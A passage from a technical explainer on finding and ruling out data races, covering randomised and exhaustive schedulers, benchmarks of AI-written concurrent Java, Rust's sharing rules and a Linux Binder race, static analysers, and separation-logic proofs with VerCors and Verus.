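Unlike repeated stress tests on one machine, PCT makes fresh random choices for each run, so a thousand runs give a thousand independent samples. However, they all use the same input, and nobody knows the depth of an undiscovered bug in advance.

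On large programs, randomised schedulers tend to find more bugs than systematic ones, according to *Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* (2025). Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang (2026) describe an alternative in *REINS*, in which an AI agent reads the code, guesses at a bug and writes down the order of events that would trigger it. A controlled scheduler then tries to enforce that order, so a wrong guess wastes time but cannot produce a false report of a crash.

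Zhang and colleagues compared the tools on 75 programs with 20 planted bugs each, allowing five hours per program. REINS found 769 of the 1,500 bugs, and SURW, the best random scheduler, found 731. PCT found 413 or 489, depending on its depth setting. No tool found much more than half, partly because each program ran on a single input and some bugs needed a different one. REINS detects only crashes, hangs and failed assertions, so it would miss a BFS that finished normally with a wrong distance.

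### Relaxed memory and Rust

A scheduler that runs one thread at a time produces only interleavings, so it can never make both reads in the store-buffering program return zero. GenMC, a model checker from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS), can find such results because it works out which writes each read could legally return. If all four accesses are relaxed atomics, each read can return either the initial zero or the other thread's 1. That gives four possible executions, including the one where both reads return zero.

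According to MPI-SWS's *GenMC* page, the tool explores every execution that the chosen memory model allows, each exactly once. It handles C, C++ and Rust, and can automatically bound loops that only wait. Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2025) built a similar tool, GPUMC, for GPU programs.

The guarantee covers only the results that the tool's memory model allows. Rust's *(WIP) Documentation for Miri-GenMC* describes an unfinished version of GenMC that runs inside Miri, an interpreter that checks Rust programs for undefined behaviour. The documentation warns that GenMC leaves out some results that C++ allows and some hardware can produce. For example, it misses the case where two threads each read a different variable, then write 1 to the variable the other thread reads, and both reads return 1. In this version, programmers must also bound every loop by hand and switch off Miri's checks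 on how pointers may share memory.

Loom and Shuttle are established tools for Rust. Loom replaces the standard threads, locks and atomics in a test with its own versions, then runs the test through its possible executions, including many that relaxed memory allows. Shuttle uses similar replacements but normally picks schedules at random, with PCT as one option. It treats every atomic operation as sequentially consistent, so it cannot find bugs that depend on weaker orderings.

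| Tool | How it explores | Exhaustive for one test input? |
|---|---|---|
| GenMC | Every execution the memory model allows | Yes, up to the loop bounds |
| Loom | Every execution it can represent | Yes, except for some relaxed results, and unless the user limits preemptions |
| Java Pathfinder | Every interleaving | Yes, if it finishes within its depth and time limits |
| CHESS | Fewest preemptions first | Up to the last bound it completes |
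| PCT, Shuttle | Random schedules | No |

These tools can also guide an AI system as it writes code. In *LLM-Driven Synthesis of Concurrent Data Structures with SMR under Weak Memory*, Dumitriu describes a system in which a language model fills in missing parts of C data structures. GenMC checks the result and returns any failing execution for the model to use in its next attempt.

### Model checking as a judge of AI-written code

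In March 2026, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues released *CONCUR*, a benchmark that uses Java Pathfinder to judge programs that language models write. They took 43 problems from a textbook on concurrent Java and added 72 variants, which a Gemini model wrote and they checked by hand. Each of the 115 problems limits the number of threads and loop iterations to keep the search small.

A program passes if it compiles and Java Pathfinder reports no error. The checks cover deadlocks, data races, uncaught exceptions and threads that never get to run, and they also reject programs that use only one thread. The search is limited to ten times the depth of the longest run of a reference solution, and to a set time, nine seconds in the sample settings. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these limits can hide errors, so a program can pass even if the search did not cover every schedule.

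They tested 23 models. The four best, and the best of the rest, scored as follows:

| Model | Passed at first attempt | Passed within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 82.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.6% | 61.7% |

Some failures may be the judge's fault. If Java Pathfinder itself crashed or ran out of resources, the program counted as wrong. Huang and colleagues list 15 such cases for Claude Opus 4.1 and four for GPT-5. If all of these programs were in fact correct, the two models would tie at 93 out of 115. (The counts need some caution, because the same breakdown gives one model 123 compilation errors on 115 programs.)

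Across all models, 829 programs passed at the first attempt. Huang and colleagues inspected 115 of them by hand and found nine that were still wrong:

- Four passed wrong values between threads.
- Two did not end their threads properly.
- Two had threads that never interacted.
- One had incomplete class definitions.

All nine programs failed to do what the problem asked. The search had not missed a data race or deadlock in any of them. In one, two threads were supposed to share a record of a server's status, but each created its own copy. Because the threads shared nothing, they could not race, and the program passed. Java Pathfinder can check an assertion under every schedule it explores, but someone has to write the assertion first.

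Nine out of 115 is 7.8%, and for a random sample of this size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 14%. The inspection is better evidence about missing functions than about missed races, which are hard to spot by reading. It also covered only programs that passed, so it doesn't show how many correct programs the judge rejected.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores are poor evidence about current systems. Huang and colleagues say they will keep adding new models to CONCUR's public leaderboard. Code from any model can be free of concurrency errors and still fail to do its task.

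### What a clean result on five vertices supports

For BFS, the three-condition check from the section on testing can serve as the missing specification. A developer could run the atomic version in GenMC on the five-vertex graph, with one thread per vertex and the check at the end of every execution. Unlike any number of ordinary test runs, a search that finishes without finding an error establishes that no execution the memory model allows, on that graph and from that source, has a data race or returns a wrong distance.

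The result covers only this graph, but the developer can repeat the search on others. There are 4,096 directed graphs on four labelled vertices, without self-loops or duplicate edges, so trying each vertex as the source takes 16,384 searches. That may be feasible for a short program, but there are about a million such graphs with five vertices and a billion with six.

The studies of real bugs give some reason to think that small test cases can expose many of them. Two or three threads on a small graph will often expose a missing atomic operation or barrier, provided that the graph makes them reach the faulty code.

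Tests on small inputs are much weaker evidence about code that behaves differently on large ones. ParEVO's BFS changes method when many vertices are active, and a five-vertex graph might never trigger the change. One of the bugs that REINS found in a Mozilla library occurs when one thread enlarges a hash table and frees the old copy while another is still reading it. If a test adds too few entries to make the table grow, even an exhaustive search of its schedules would miss this bug.

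## What compilers and static analysers can guarantee

A compiler or static analyser works from the code alone, so a single result can cover every input graph and every interleaving, whereas a search through thread schedules covers one input at a time. However, a sound tool also rejects many correct programs.

### Rust's rule on sharing

Rust's compiler allows a value to have either one reference that can change it or any number of references that can only read it, but never both at once. A data race needs two threads to reach the same location while at least one of them writes, so this rule excludes it. For example, the compiler rejects the double assignment to the `updated` flag in BFS:

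```
let mut updated = false;
thread::scope(|s| {
    s.spawn(|| { updated = true; });
    s.spawn(|| { updated = true; });   // error
});
```

Each `s.spawn` starts a thread. The first thread may hold its writable reference to `updated` until the end of the block, so the second thread cannot have one too. A C++ compiler accepts the equivalent program.

The compiler also rejects the program if the flag is a `Cell`, a wrapper whose contents can change even through a shared reference. It does so because it checks two properties of types, called traits. `Send` means a value can safely move to another thread, and `Sync` means several threads can safely hold references to the same value. `Cell` lacks `Sync` because it writes to memory without synchronisation. `AtomicBool` has `Sync`, so the program compiles if the flag has that type and the threads use atomic stores.

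The traits also prevent less visible races. `Rc` is a pointer that counts how many copies of itself exist and frees the memory when the count reaches zero. Its counter is a plain integer, so two threads copying the pointer at the same time could lose an increment, and the program might then free memory that is still in use. `Rc` therefore lacks `Send`. A variant called `Arc` counts atomically and can move between threads.

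A program written entirely in safe Rust has no data races or memory errors, whatever its input or schedule, provided that the compiler works correctly and any unchecked code in the libraries is sound. Researchers have proved Rust's type system sound, but only for subsets of the language, as Abdi, Posluns and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Is Parallelism Fearless and Zero-Cost with Rust?*

The guarantee doesn't cover the other properties in the first section's table. Safe Rust accepts the bank transfer that overdraws the account, programs that deadlock, and a BFS that gives the source a distance of 1.

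### What unsafe code gives up

Some correct programs cannot satisfy these rules. *A Practical Analysis of Rust's Concurrency Story* (2019) cites algorithms without locks, which may avoid races through complicated invariants that the compiler cannot check. For such cases, Rust has `unsafe` blocks, where a programmer can use raw pointers and skip bounds checks. Rust's rules still apply inside the block, but the programmer is responsible for following them.

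Most Rust programs depend on unsafe code, because the standard library uses it to build vectors, threads and locks. Programmers usually put unsafe code inside a function that makes the necessary checks. Abdi and colleagues give the example of the library function that removes an element from a vector, which confirms that the index is in range before moving the remaining elements through raw pointers. If such checks are right, no safe caller can cause undefined behaviour.

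If the reasoning is wrong, the result can be a data race. MITRE's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) describes one in the Rust version of Binder, the Linux kernel driver through which Android processes communicate. According to PT Security's *PT-2025-51673 · Linux · Linux Kernel* (2025), this was the first flaw in the kernel's Rust code to be listed in the CVE catalogue of security flaws.

The driver keeps linked lists, in which each element points to its neighbours. An unsafe operation removes an element from a list, and removal changes those pointers. A comment above it argued that the operation was safe because the element was never inserted into another node's list, so it had to be either in this list or in none. But another function did the following:

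1. It took the lock.
2. It moved all the elements to a temporary list.
3. It released the lock.
4. It went through the temporary list.

During the last step, another thread could try to remove an element from the original list while the element was in the temporary one. Both threads then changed the same pointers. The resulting memory corruption crashed the kernel, and the record includes a crash log from an Android build. The fix, released in Linux 6.18.1, takes elements directly off the original list.

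The compiler does not check claims made in comments, so they depend on human review unless someone proves them with a verifier such as Verus. The same applies to the raw pointers in ParEVO's evolved programs.

Miri can check some unsafe code by interpreting a Rust program step by step. It reports many kinds of undefined behaviour, including out-of-bounds accesses, uses of freed memory, data races and violations of the rules on references. Unlike a sanitiser, it can detect language-level errors that leave no trace in the compiled program. But each run covers only one input and one schedule, with the schedule set by a random seed. Miri is also far slower than compiled code and cannot run most code written in other languages. To find the Binder race with Miri, a developer would have had to extract the list code from the kernel and write a test in which one thread walked the temporary list while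 another removed an element.

### Fourteen benchmarks in Rust

How much parallel code fits into safe Rust depends on its memory accesses. Abdi and colleagues translated 12 programs from a C++ collection, the Problem Based Benchmark Suite, into Rust. They added breadth-first search and a shortest-path program, then classified every access to shared data in the parallel parts of the code:

| Access by each task | Example | Share of accesses | How Rust can prevent races |
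|---|---|---|---|
| Only reads | Summing an array | 11% | Compile-time check |
| Writes to its own element, block or half | `a[i] = …` | 60% | Compile-time check, with help from a library |
| Writes to a range given by an array | `out[start[i]]` up to `out[start[i+1] - 1]` | 7% | Cheap run-time check |
| Writes to one element given by an array | `out[p[i]] = …` | 13% | Costly run-time check, or atomics |
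| Writes to elements that others may also use | `dist[n] = …` in BFS | 9% | Atomics or locks |

For the 60%, the library is Rayon, which divides work among threads. The compiler treats a vector as a single object, so on its own it rejects a loop in which each task writes one element. Rayon uses unsafe code internally to give each task a reference to its own element. If the task also tries to read its neighbour's element, the program does not compile. None of this adds running time.

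The remaining 29% are irregular, and each of the 14 programs has some. These shares count places in the source code, so they do not measure how much running time each kind takes.

For writes to ranges, a function can check that the starting positions never decrease. This condition is also part of the specification for BFS's `start` array, and Abdi and colleagues found that checking it added negligible overhead. For `out[p[i]]`, the function has to check that no position appears twice in `p`, which made one program 2.8 times slower. The compiler also accepts relaxed atomic stores, which remove the data race but not the race condition. If a bug puts the same position in `p` twice, one value still silently overwrites another.

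Atomics barely slowed most of the programs, because those programs needed only relaxed loads and stores. The exception was a histogram program whose records were too large for atomic operations, so it needed locks, which made it four times slower. On average, the programs tested took 1.3 times as long on one thread and 2.1 times as long on 24 when unsafe code was replaced with checks or synchronisation. An optimiser rewarded for speed therefore has a strong incentive to use unsafe code in a few programs, but little incentive to use it in the rest.

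The Rust versions that kept unsafe code for the patterns where safe code adds high overhead were 1.09 times as fast as the C++ ones on a single thread, but 1.44 times slower on 24 threads. Abdi and colleagues suspect that Rayon distributes work less efficiently than the C++ system, so the difference may have little to do with the overhead of Rust's checks.

The translation also exposed a race in the C++ collection. One program marks which characters occur in a text, and several tasks may write 1 to the same entry at once, which is another "benign" race. Rust's compiler rejected the code until Abdi and colleagues made the stores atomic.

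Atomics can slow code down more on GPUs. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026) compared versions of one irregular kernel in Rust, CUDA C++ and Triton, another GPU language. Rust's performance was close to CUDA's on the irregular part. The remaining gap came largely from atomic loads, which cannot use the GPU's fastest cache if other blocks may change the value. This explanation is somewhat tentative, since the paper reports eleven earlier mistakes about the same gap. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (2026) proposes safe Rust for GPU kernels. Simon Cooksey, the author of the underlying memory model, confirmed its argument for race freedom.

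### Libraries that organise the sharing

A library can also prevent races by taking over the writes. ParlayLib does this in C++. Its `tabulate` operation calls a function for each index and stores each result in its own position, while `reduce` combines the values of a sequence. This code counts the edges of a graph with `n` vertices:

```
auto degree = parlay::tabulate(n, [&](size_t v) {
    return start[v+1] - start[v];
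});
auto total = parlay::reduce(degree);
```

The programmer writes no synchronisation. If the library is correct, there is no race on `degree` or on the partial sums. But ParlayLib also has a general parallel loop, and C++ accepts this version too:

```
long total = 0;
parlay::parallel_for(0, n, [&](size_t v) {
    total += start[v+1] - start[v];
});
```

Every task now updates `total` without synchronisation, so the program has a data race and may lose some of the additions. Rust's compiler rejects the same loop written with Rayon. Even `tabulate` is safe only if the function passed to it has no harmful side effects. The `[&]` gives the function access to all the surrounding variables, and nothing stops it from writing to them.

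*ParEVO*'s claim that library-based code has structurally fewer races is therefore reasonable for programs built from operations like `tabulate` and `reduce`. It is much weaker for graph searches in which each task writes to its neighbours' entries, because the programmer must still supply the atomic operations. `reduce` also requires a combining function that is associative, meaning that the grouping of the values does not affect the result. Subtraction is not associative, so it would give a wrong result even without a race.

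### Why static analysers raise false alarms

Most existing C and C++ code has neither Rust's rules nor such a library, so a static analyser has to work out which accesses can conflict. Many analysers use abstract interpretation, which replaces the values a variable can take with a simpler description that includes them all. Suppose one thread writes to positions 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 of an array, and another writes to 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. An analyser that describes positions by their range records 0–8 for the first thread and 1–9 for the second. The ranges overlap, so it reports a possible race, although the threads never touch the same element.

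An analyser that also tracks whether numbers are odd or even would avoid this false alarm, but that would not help with the writes to `out[p[i]]` in the first section. Analysers may similarly treat all the elements of an array as one location, or all the threads started by one line of code as a single thread that can run alongside itself. For locks, the analyser has to err in the opposite direction, counting a lock as held only if the thread holds it on every path to the access.

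The verdict is sound because the simplified descriptions include every real behaviour. If no two descriptions can conflict, no real execution has a race.

The annual software verification competition, SV-COMP, measures how often such tools reach a verdict. The 2026 contest set 986 tasks on data races in C programs, of which 773 were race-free and 213 had a race. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per task. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, give the scoring rules: 2 points for correctly reporting that a program is race-free, 1 for correctly reporting a race, −16 for a false alarm and −32 for passing a program that has a race. The maximum was 1,759. On the results page of SV-COMP (2026), the four highest ranked scores were:

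| Tool | Score |
|---|---|
| Goblint | 1,426 |
| RacerF | 1,398 |
| Deagle | 1,352 |
| UGemCutter | 1,337 |

CoOpeRace, which combines existing verifiers and was therefore not eligible for a ranking, scored 1,439.

Goblint uses abstract interpretation. Beyer and Strejček's totals show that all its points across the contest's C categories came from proofs, none of which was wrong. Its score here therefore means that it proved 713 of the 773 race-free programs, or 92%, free of races. It left 273 programs undecided, 213 of which had a race. An undecided verdict from Goblint was therefore a good reason to suspect a race in this collection, but how good a reason it is depends on the mix of programs.

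A high score doesn't imply soundness. Under these rules, a tool gains points on average by answering "race-free" if more than about 94% of those answers are right. Across all the concurrency tasks, which also cover properties such as memory safety, the winner, Deagle, wrongly passed three programs, and the third-placed tool, iekke, wrongly passed 22. Another tool, CSeq, scored −4,222 on data races, which requires at least 132 wrong answers.

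An outsider also cannot easily check the verdicts. For some properties, a tool must supply a "witness" that a separate program can use to verify its answer. Beyer and Strejček list no supported witness format for the verdict that a program is race-free, so anyone who relies on that verdict has to trust the tool. Developers can test their tools on the public tasks before the contest, so the tools may do worse on unfamiliar code.

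### Two threads in place of thousands

GPU kernels run too many threads for a static tool to consider each one individually. GPUVerify (Betts, Chong and colleagues, *GPUVerify*, 2012) reduces the problem to two threads. A data race always involves exactly two threads, so if no pair can race, the kernel has no race. The tool therefore checks one pair whose thread numbers, s and t, can be any two different values.

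Suppose thread i of a kernel runs this line:

```
A[i] = A[i + 1];
```

Thread s reads position s + 1 and writes position s, while thread t reads t + 1 and writes t. GPUVerify asks an automatic solver whether any of these accesses can conflict. They can if s = t + 1, for example when s is 1 and t is 0: thread 1 writes `A[1]` while thread 0 reads it. A barrier between the read and the write removes the race:

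```
x = A[i + 1];
barrier();
A[i] = x;
```

Both threads only read before the barrier, and after it they write to different positions, s and t. The proof therefore covers every pair of threads in a block, whether the block has 32 threads or 1,024.

GPUVerify also considers only one schedule. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that if threads synchronise only at barriers, a race-free kernel behaves the same way under every schedule, so checking one is enough as long as the tool detects any race that exists. The guarantee for fork-join programs in the section on sanitisers relies on similar reasoning but covers only one input, whereas GPUVerify's analysis is not limited to one input.

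The other threads can still change shared memory, so GPUVerify treats any value read from it as arbitrary. This causes no false alarm for `x` above, because the kernel only copies it. If the kernel used `x` as a position to write to, the tool would report a race even if the values in `A` were all different, because under this assumption two threads could have the same `x`.

To verify a loop, GPUVerify needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop and stays true after each round. It generates many candidates from patterns common in real kernels, then repeatedly discards those it cannot prove. Suppose thread i of N writes to positions i, i + N, i + 2N and so on. GPUVerify would discard "the position equals i", which is false after one round, and keep "the position leaves remainder i when divided by N". The remaining invariant shows that different threads never write to the same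 position.

According to *Implementing and Evaluating Candidate-Based Invariant Generation* (2016), GPUVerify is sound apart from bugs in the tool and "a number of pragmatic assumptions", but it can report errors that do not exist. Faial, another tool for CUDA, addresses this problem. *Provable GPU Data-Races in Static Race Detection* (2022) identifies a class of kernels for which Faial's alarms are always real.

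In BFS, the index `n` in `dist[n]` comes from the `edges` array, so GPUVerify has to assume that two threads can reach the same vertex. The resulting alarm is correct for the version with plain accesses. The variant that reads old distances from one array and writes only `next[v]` in another suits the method much better, because each thread has a different `v`. Its `updated` flag would still need to be handled separately.

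### Language models as race detectors

A language model can also classify code as having a race or not. A comparison presented at the Internetware 2026 conference tested models with between 4 billion and 235 billion parameters against conventional tools, including ThreadSanitizer and two static analysers, OpenRace and SVF. It used more than 3,950 files, with over 1.4 million lines of code, from standard benchmarks, verification tasks based on the Linux kernel and large real projects.

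An agent that worked through the code in several stages had the highest F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported races that are real) with recall (the share of real races that are reported). It was much more precise than the conventional tools and had similar recall, although it neither compiled nor ran the programs. The models' false alarms also came from different code patterns than the tools' false alarms, so using both may help.

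Jain and Purandare (January 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in *Assessing Large Language Models in Comprehending and Verifying Concurrent Programs*. The better ones identified data races and deadlocks well when they could assume that threads simply interleave, but all five had difficulty with relaxed memory, even in very small programs. The test set included 25 short tests of what processors may reorder. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

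Better language models will miss fewer races, but a high average score does not make a detector sound. A detector with 95% precision and 80% recall has an F1 score of 87%, yet it passes one racy program in five. Rust's compiler and GPUVerify can miss a race only if one of their assumptions fails or the tool has a bug. A language model's verdict is not guaranteed under any stated assumptions, and small changes to the code or the prompt may alter it.

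Selecting the fastest program that passes makes this worse, as it does with tests. If misses are independent, at least one of 20 racy candidates gets past this detector about 99% of the time. A report of a race is easier to use than a report of no race, because a developer can confirm it by reproducing the accesses under a race detector or a controlled scheduler. When the model reports no race, the developer has nothing to check unless the model also writes a proof that another program can verify.

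## Proving race freedom with separation logic

A machine-checked proof derives a precise claim about a program from its code, using rules that a computer can check. The claim might be that no run of the program has a data race. The proof treats the input and the number of threads as symbols, like x in algebra, so it covers all their values. Separation logic adds rules about which thread may use which memory, so a verifier can check each thread on its own without going through the possible schedules.

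### Contracts and loop invariants

A function's contract consists of a precondition, which the caller must make true before the function starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when the function returns. The verifier checks that, if the precondition is true, the function's code makes the postcondition true. At each call, it uses only the called function's contract.

A loop may run any number of times, so the verifier cannot follow it round by round and needs an invariant. GPUVerify guesses its invariants, but for richer properties the programmer usually has to write them. Here is line 1 of BFS as a sequential loop, with annotations in a simplified notation:

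```
requires  n >= 0, and dist has n entries
ensures   every entry of dist is INF

v = 0
while v < n:
    invariant  0 <= v <= n, and dist[0] to dist[v-1] are INF
    dist[v] = INF
    v = v + 1
```

The verifier makes three checks:

1. Before the first round, `v` is 0, so the invariant concerns no entries and is true.
2. If the invariant is true before a round, it is true afterwards, because the round sets one more entry and adds 1 to `v`.
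3. When the loop stops, `v` equals `n`, so the invariant covers the whole array and the postcondition follows.

These checks are enough for an array of any length, but they don't show that the loop ends. Without the last line, `v` would never change and the loop would run forever, yet all three checks would still succeed. They establish partial correctness, which means that if the program ends, its postcondition is true. VerCors, a verifier of parallel programs, does not try to prove that programs end, according to its tutorial, *Introduction*.

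### Permissions

With several threads, this argument breaks down. Another thread could write to `dist[0]` between two rounds, and the invariant would no longer be true. Separation logic prevents this with permissions. When a program allocates a memory location, it gains a permission of 1 for that location. Threads can split the permission into fractions, pass the fractions on and join them again, under three rules:

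- A write needs the whole permission, 1.
- A read needs a fraction greater than 0.
- The fractions for one location never add up to more than 1.

A thread with half the permission for `x` holds `Perm(x, 1/2)`. The symbol `**` joins two claims and adds up their permissions, so `Perm(x, 1/2) ** Perm(x, 1/2)` amounts to `Perm(x, 1)`. If a thread holds `Perm(x, 1) ** Perm(y, 1)`, then `x` and `y` must be different locations, because the permissions for one location can't total more than 1. Permissions exist only in the proof and add no runtime overhead.

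While a thread holds any fraction of the permission for a location, no other thread can hold 1, so no other thread can change the value. Anything the verifier has proved about that value therefore stays true however the other threads interleave. So the verifier can check a single thread, with its number t left as a symbol, and the result holds for every thread and every schedule.

The rules resemble Rust's rule on references, but a programmer can attach permissions to conditions that Rust's compiler can't check. For the writes to `out[p[i]]` from the first section, where GPUVerify has to report a possible race, the programmer can make "the entries of `p` are all different" a precondition and give thread `i` the permission `Perm(out[p[i]], 1)`. The permissions for each location then add up to at most 1, so the proof succeeds. The caller has to prove that `p` satisfies the precondition.

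### Why a verified program has no data race

Amighi, Darabi and colleagues, in *Specification and Verification of Atomic Operations in GPGPU Programs*, prove race freedom for verified GPU kernels by contradiction. Suppose that two threads race on some location:

1. At least one of the accesses is a write, which needs a permission of 1. The other needs a fraction p greater than 0. Together they need at least 1 + p, which is more than 1.
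2. Permissions pass between running threads only when the threads synchronise. Nothing orders the two accesses, so no permission changed hands between them.
3. The thread that made the later access must therefore have held its permission already when the earlier access took place. At that moment the two threads held more than 1 between them, which the rules forbid.

Memory safety follows from the same check. No thread has permission for a location that isn't in any live object, so the check rejects a read of `edges[5]` in the five-entry array, just as it rejects a racing access, because the thread lacks the permission it needs. To free memory, a thread has to give up the whole permission for it, so no thread can use that memory afterwards.

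### Writing a cell, then reading a neighbour's

In an example adapted from Amighi and colleagues, each of `n` threads writes its own number into array `a`, waits at a barrier, then copies its neighbour's number into array `b`. The last thread's neighbour is thread 0, so the code uses the remainder operator `%`. This is the code for thread `t` with its contract:

```
requires  Perm(a[t], 1) ** Perm(b[t], 1)
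ensures   Perm(b[t], 1) ** b[t] == (t+1) % n

a[t] = t
barrier
    requires  Perm(a[t], 1) ** a[t] == t
    ensures   Perm(a[(t+1) % n], 1/2) ** a[(t+1) % n] == (t+1) % n
b[t] = a[(t+1) % n]
```

The barrier has its own contract. Each thread gives up the permissions listed under `requires` and receives those listed under `ensures`. The thread keeps its permission for `b[t]` throughout.

The proof follows the program:

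1. **Start.** The caller holds the whole permission for both arrays and gives thread `t` its own cell in each. No two threads have the same number, so the caller never gives away the same cell twice.
2. **First write.** The thread needs 1 for `a[t]` and has it. Afterwards, `a[t]` equals `t`.
3. **Barrier.** For each cell of `a`, one thread hands in a permission of 1. Only one thread has that cell as its neighbour's, so only 1/2 goes out again. The barrier doesn't create any permission. Every thread has also shown that its cell contains its own number, so the neighbour's cell must contain `(t+1) % n`.
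4. **Read and second write.** The thread needs some fraction for its neighbour's cell and has 1/2. It needs 1 for `b[t]` and still has it. The value it copies is `(t+1) % n`, as the postcondition requires.

With four threads, `b` ends up as 1, 2, 3, 0. The same argument holds for 1,024 threads, and it doesn't depend on which thread reaches the barrier first.

The other half of each permission for `a` disappears at the barrier. VerCors' tutorial calls this a permission leak. It can't cause a race, but the caller doesn't get `a` back, so any later code there that uses the array would fail to verify. To fix this, the barrier can also give each thread half of the permission for its own cell, and the threads can return both halves at the end, so that each cell's permission adds up to 1 again.

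Without the barrier, thread `t` holds permissions for `a[t]` and `b[t]` after the first write, but with two or more threads it holds none for its neighbour's cell, so VerCors reports `InsufficientPermission` at the read.

No split of the permissions can repair the proof, because the program has a race. If the precondition also gives each thread half of its neighbour's cell, each cell needs 1 for the thread that writes it and 1/2 for the thread that reads it, and no caller can supply 3/2. If each thread instead starts with half of its own cell and half of its neighbour's, the totals come to 1, but the proof fails at the write to `a[t]`, which needs the whole permission.

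The barrier rule depends on every thread reaching the barrier. Amighi and colleagues assume that if the threads of a block arrive at a barrier, they all arrive at the same one. Chatterjee and colleagues extended VerCors to check this in some cases. It now rejects a barrier that only thread 0 of a larger block reaches, for instance. A GPU barrier synchronises only one block, so the example as written is valid for a single block. If a barrier orders only accesses to the block's shared memory, threads cannot use it to exchange permissions for global memory.

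Hobor and Gherghina proved a barrier rule of this kind sound for ordinary processor threads in *Barriers in Concurrent Separation Logic* (2012), and checked the proof in Coq (now called Rocq), a program for verifying mathematical proofs. VerCors assumes that the barrier itself works, whereas Appel's *Parallel Dot Product* (2022) verifies a program that builds its barrier from semaphores, simple signals that threads can wait for.

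### Invariants for atomic updates

Handing out cells doesn't work for a counter that every thread updates. No thread can keep the whole permission for it, and a fraction isn't enough to write. Instead, the proof puts the permission into an invariant, which belongs to no thread. A thread can use the permission only during an atomic operation, and must restore the invariant before the operation ends. Since only one atomic operation on the counter happens at a time, two threads never hold the permission at once.

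For race freedom, the invariant `Perm(count, 1)` is enough. It doesn't show that the final count is right. To prove that, Amighi and colleagues add ghost code, which exists only for the proof and has no effect on the running program. In their kernel, each thread adds a number of its own to a shared total. If all the numbers are 1, it becomes the counter from the first section. The ghost array `done` records which threads have made their addition:

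```
invariant  Perm(count, 1)
           ** Perm(done[i], 1/2) for every i
           ** count == done[0] + ... + done[n-1]

thread t:
    requires  Perm(done[t], 1/2) ** done[t] == 0
    ensures   Perm(done[t], 1/2) ** done[t] == 1

    atomic:
        count = count + 1
        done[t] = 1          (ghost code)
```

The invariant holds half the permission for `done[t]`, and thread `t` holds the other half. During the atomic operation the thread has both halves, so it can write to `done[t]`. The count and the sum of `done` each rise by 1, so the invariant is true again. The thread then returns the invariant's half and keeps its own. After that, no other thread can change `done[t]`, because no other thread can get both halves. When all `n` threads have finished, every entry of `done` is 1, so the count must be `n`.

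If the programmer splits the increment into an atomic load of `count` and a separate atomic store of the loaded value plus one, the program has no data race but can lose increments. The proof of race freedom still succeeds, because the thread has the whole permission for `count` during each operation. The proof of the final count fails, because the thread has to give up the invariant between the two operations. When it gets the invariant back, `count` still equals the sum of `done` but may not equal the value loaded earlier, so the verifier cannot show that `count` will equal the sum of `done` after the store.

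The basic proof gives memory safety and race freedom, but any claim about the output needs a further specification, which can be partial. For example, a programmer who adds up non-negative numbers could put `count >= 0` in the invariant, without any ghost code, and prove only that the total never becomes negative.

Amighi and colleagues also combine atomics with a barrier. In a kernel with many blocks, the threads first atomically add their numbers to their block's total. After a barrier, one thread per block adds that total to a global one. Threads update the block's total before the barrier and only read it afterwards, so it needs a different invariant on each side. The invariant depends on a ghost variable called `region`, which switches from 0 to 1 at the barrier.

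Locks use invariants in the same way. A thread that takes a lock receives the permissions in the lock's invariant and must return them when it releases the lock. Attempting such a proof would have exposed the race in the Linux Binder driver from the previous section. Both threads needed the whole permission for the same pointers, and nothing ordered their writes, so at least one of the two threads' proofs would have failed.

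### Three families of tools

VerCors, Verus and Iris build on these ideas but differ in how much of the proof they automate and in what their users have to trust.

| | VerCors | Verus | Iris and RustBelt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Java, C, OpenCL, CUDA and its own language, PVL | Rust | Formal models of languages, including a core of Rust |
| Automation | A solver fills in the proof between annotations | A solver fills in the proof between annotations | A person guides the proof step by step |
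| Memory model | Sequential consistency, with a research extension for relaxed atomics | Sequentially consistent atomics | Depends on the language model; RustBelt has a later version for relaxed memory |
| Trusted parts | VerCors, the Viper verifier, the Z3 solver and any unchecked contracts | Verus, Z3 and anything marked as trusted | Rocq's proof checker and the language model |

Anyone who runs the resulting program also trusts its compiler, and a proof is only as good as its specification.

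**VerCors** translates annotated programs into the language of another verifier, Viper, which passes the resulting logical questions to an automatic solver, Z3. The annotations can be longer than the code. *Scalable Deductive Verification of Data-Level Parallel Programs* (Van den Haak, Wijs and Huisman, 2026) includes a kernel that swaps two arrays, with seven lines of code and about 19 lines of annotations. Thread `t` of `N` handles positions `t`, `t + N`, `t + 2N` and so on. The loop invariant has to give the permissions for these positions and distinguish those already swapped from those that still hold their old values.

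Even with good annotations, the solver may run for too long or give up. Many annotations are about every element of an array, and the solver uses pattern matching to determine when to apply them to a particular element. The pattern `a[x]` matches `a[5]`, but the solver can't use a pattern such as `a[t + i*N]` because it contains arithmetic. Van den Haak and colleagues rewrite such statements to be about `a[x]` for every `x` that has the right remainder when divided by `N`. They proved this step correct in about 2,500 lines of Lean, another proof checker. They also let programmers declare that two arrays do not overlap, so the solver doesn't have to consider overlap at every write. On a set of typical GPU kernels, these techniques made verification nine times as fast on average, and up to 150 times as fast.

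A failed proof is therefore weak evidence of a bug. *ProofWright* (2025), which uses VerCors to check AI-written GPU kernels, acknowledges that some correct programs may not be verifiable even with hints.

A successful VerCors proof can also depend on assumptions that the tool did not check. If a C function has a contract but no code, VerCors assumes the contract is true. According to its tutorial, VerCors checks a barrier's contract if it is written before the curly braces, but accepts it unchecked if it is written inside them. VerCors also does not warn about deadlocks or about a thread that takes the same lock twice, and the tutorial cautions that either mistake can make the verdict unsound.

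**Verus** keeps the program, its contracts and its ghost code in the same Rust file. Rust's own rules settle who may use most of the data, so programmers mainly need explicit permissions for raw pointers and shared state. For shared state they can use a tokenised state machine. The guide from Verus describes three steps:

1. Devise an abstract version of the program that is easy to reason about and can be divided among the threads.
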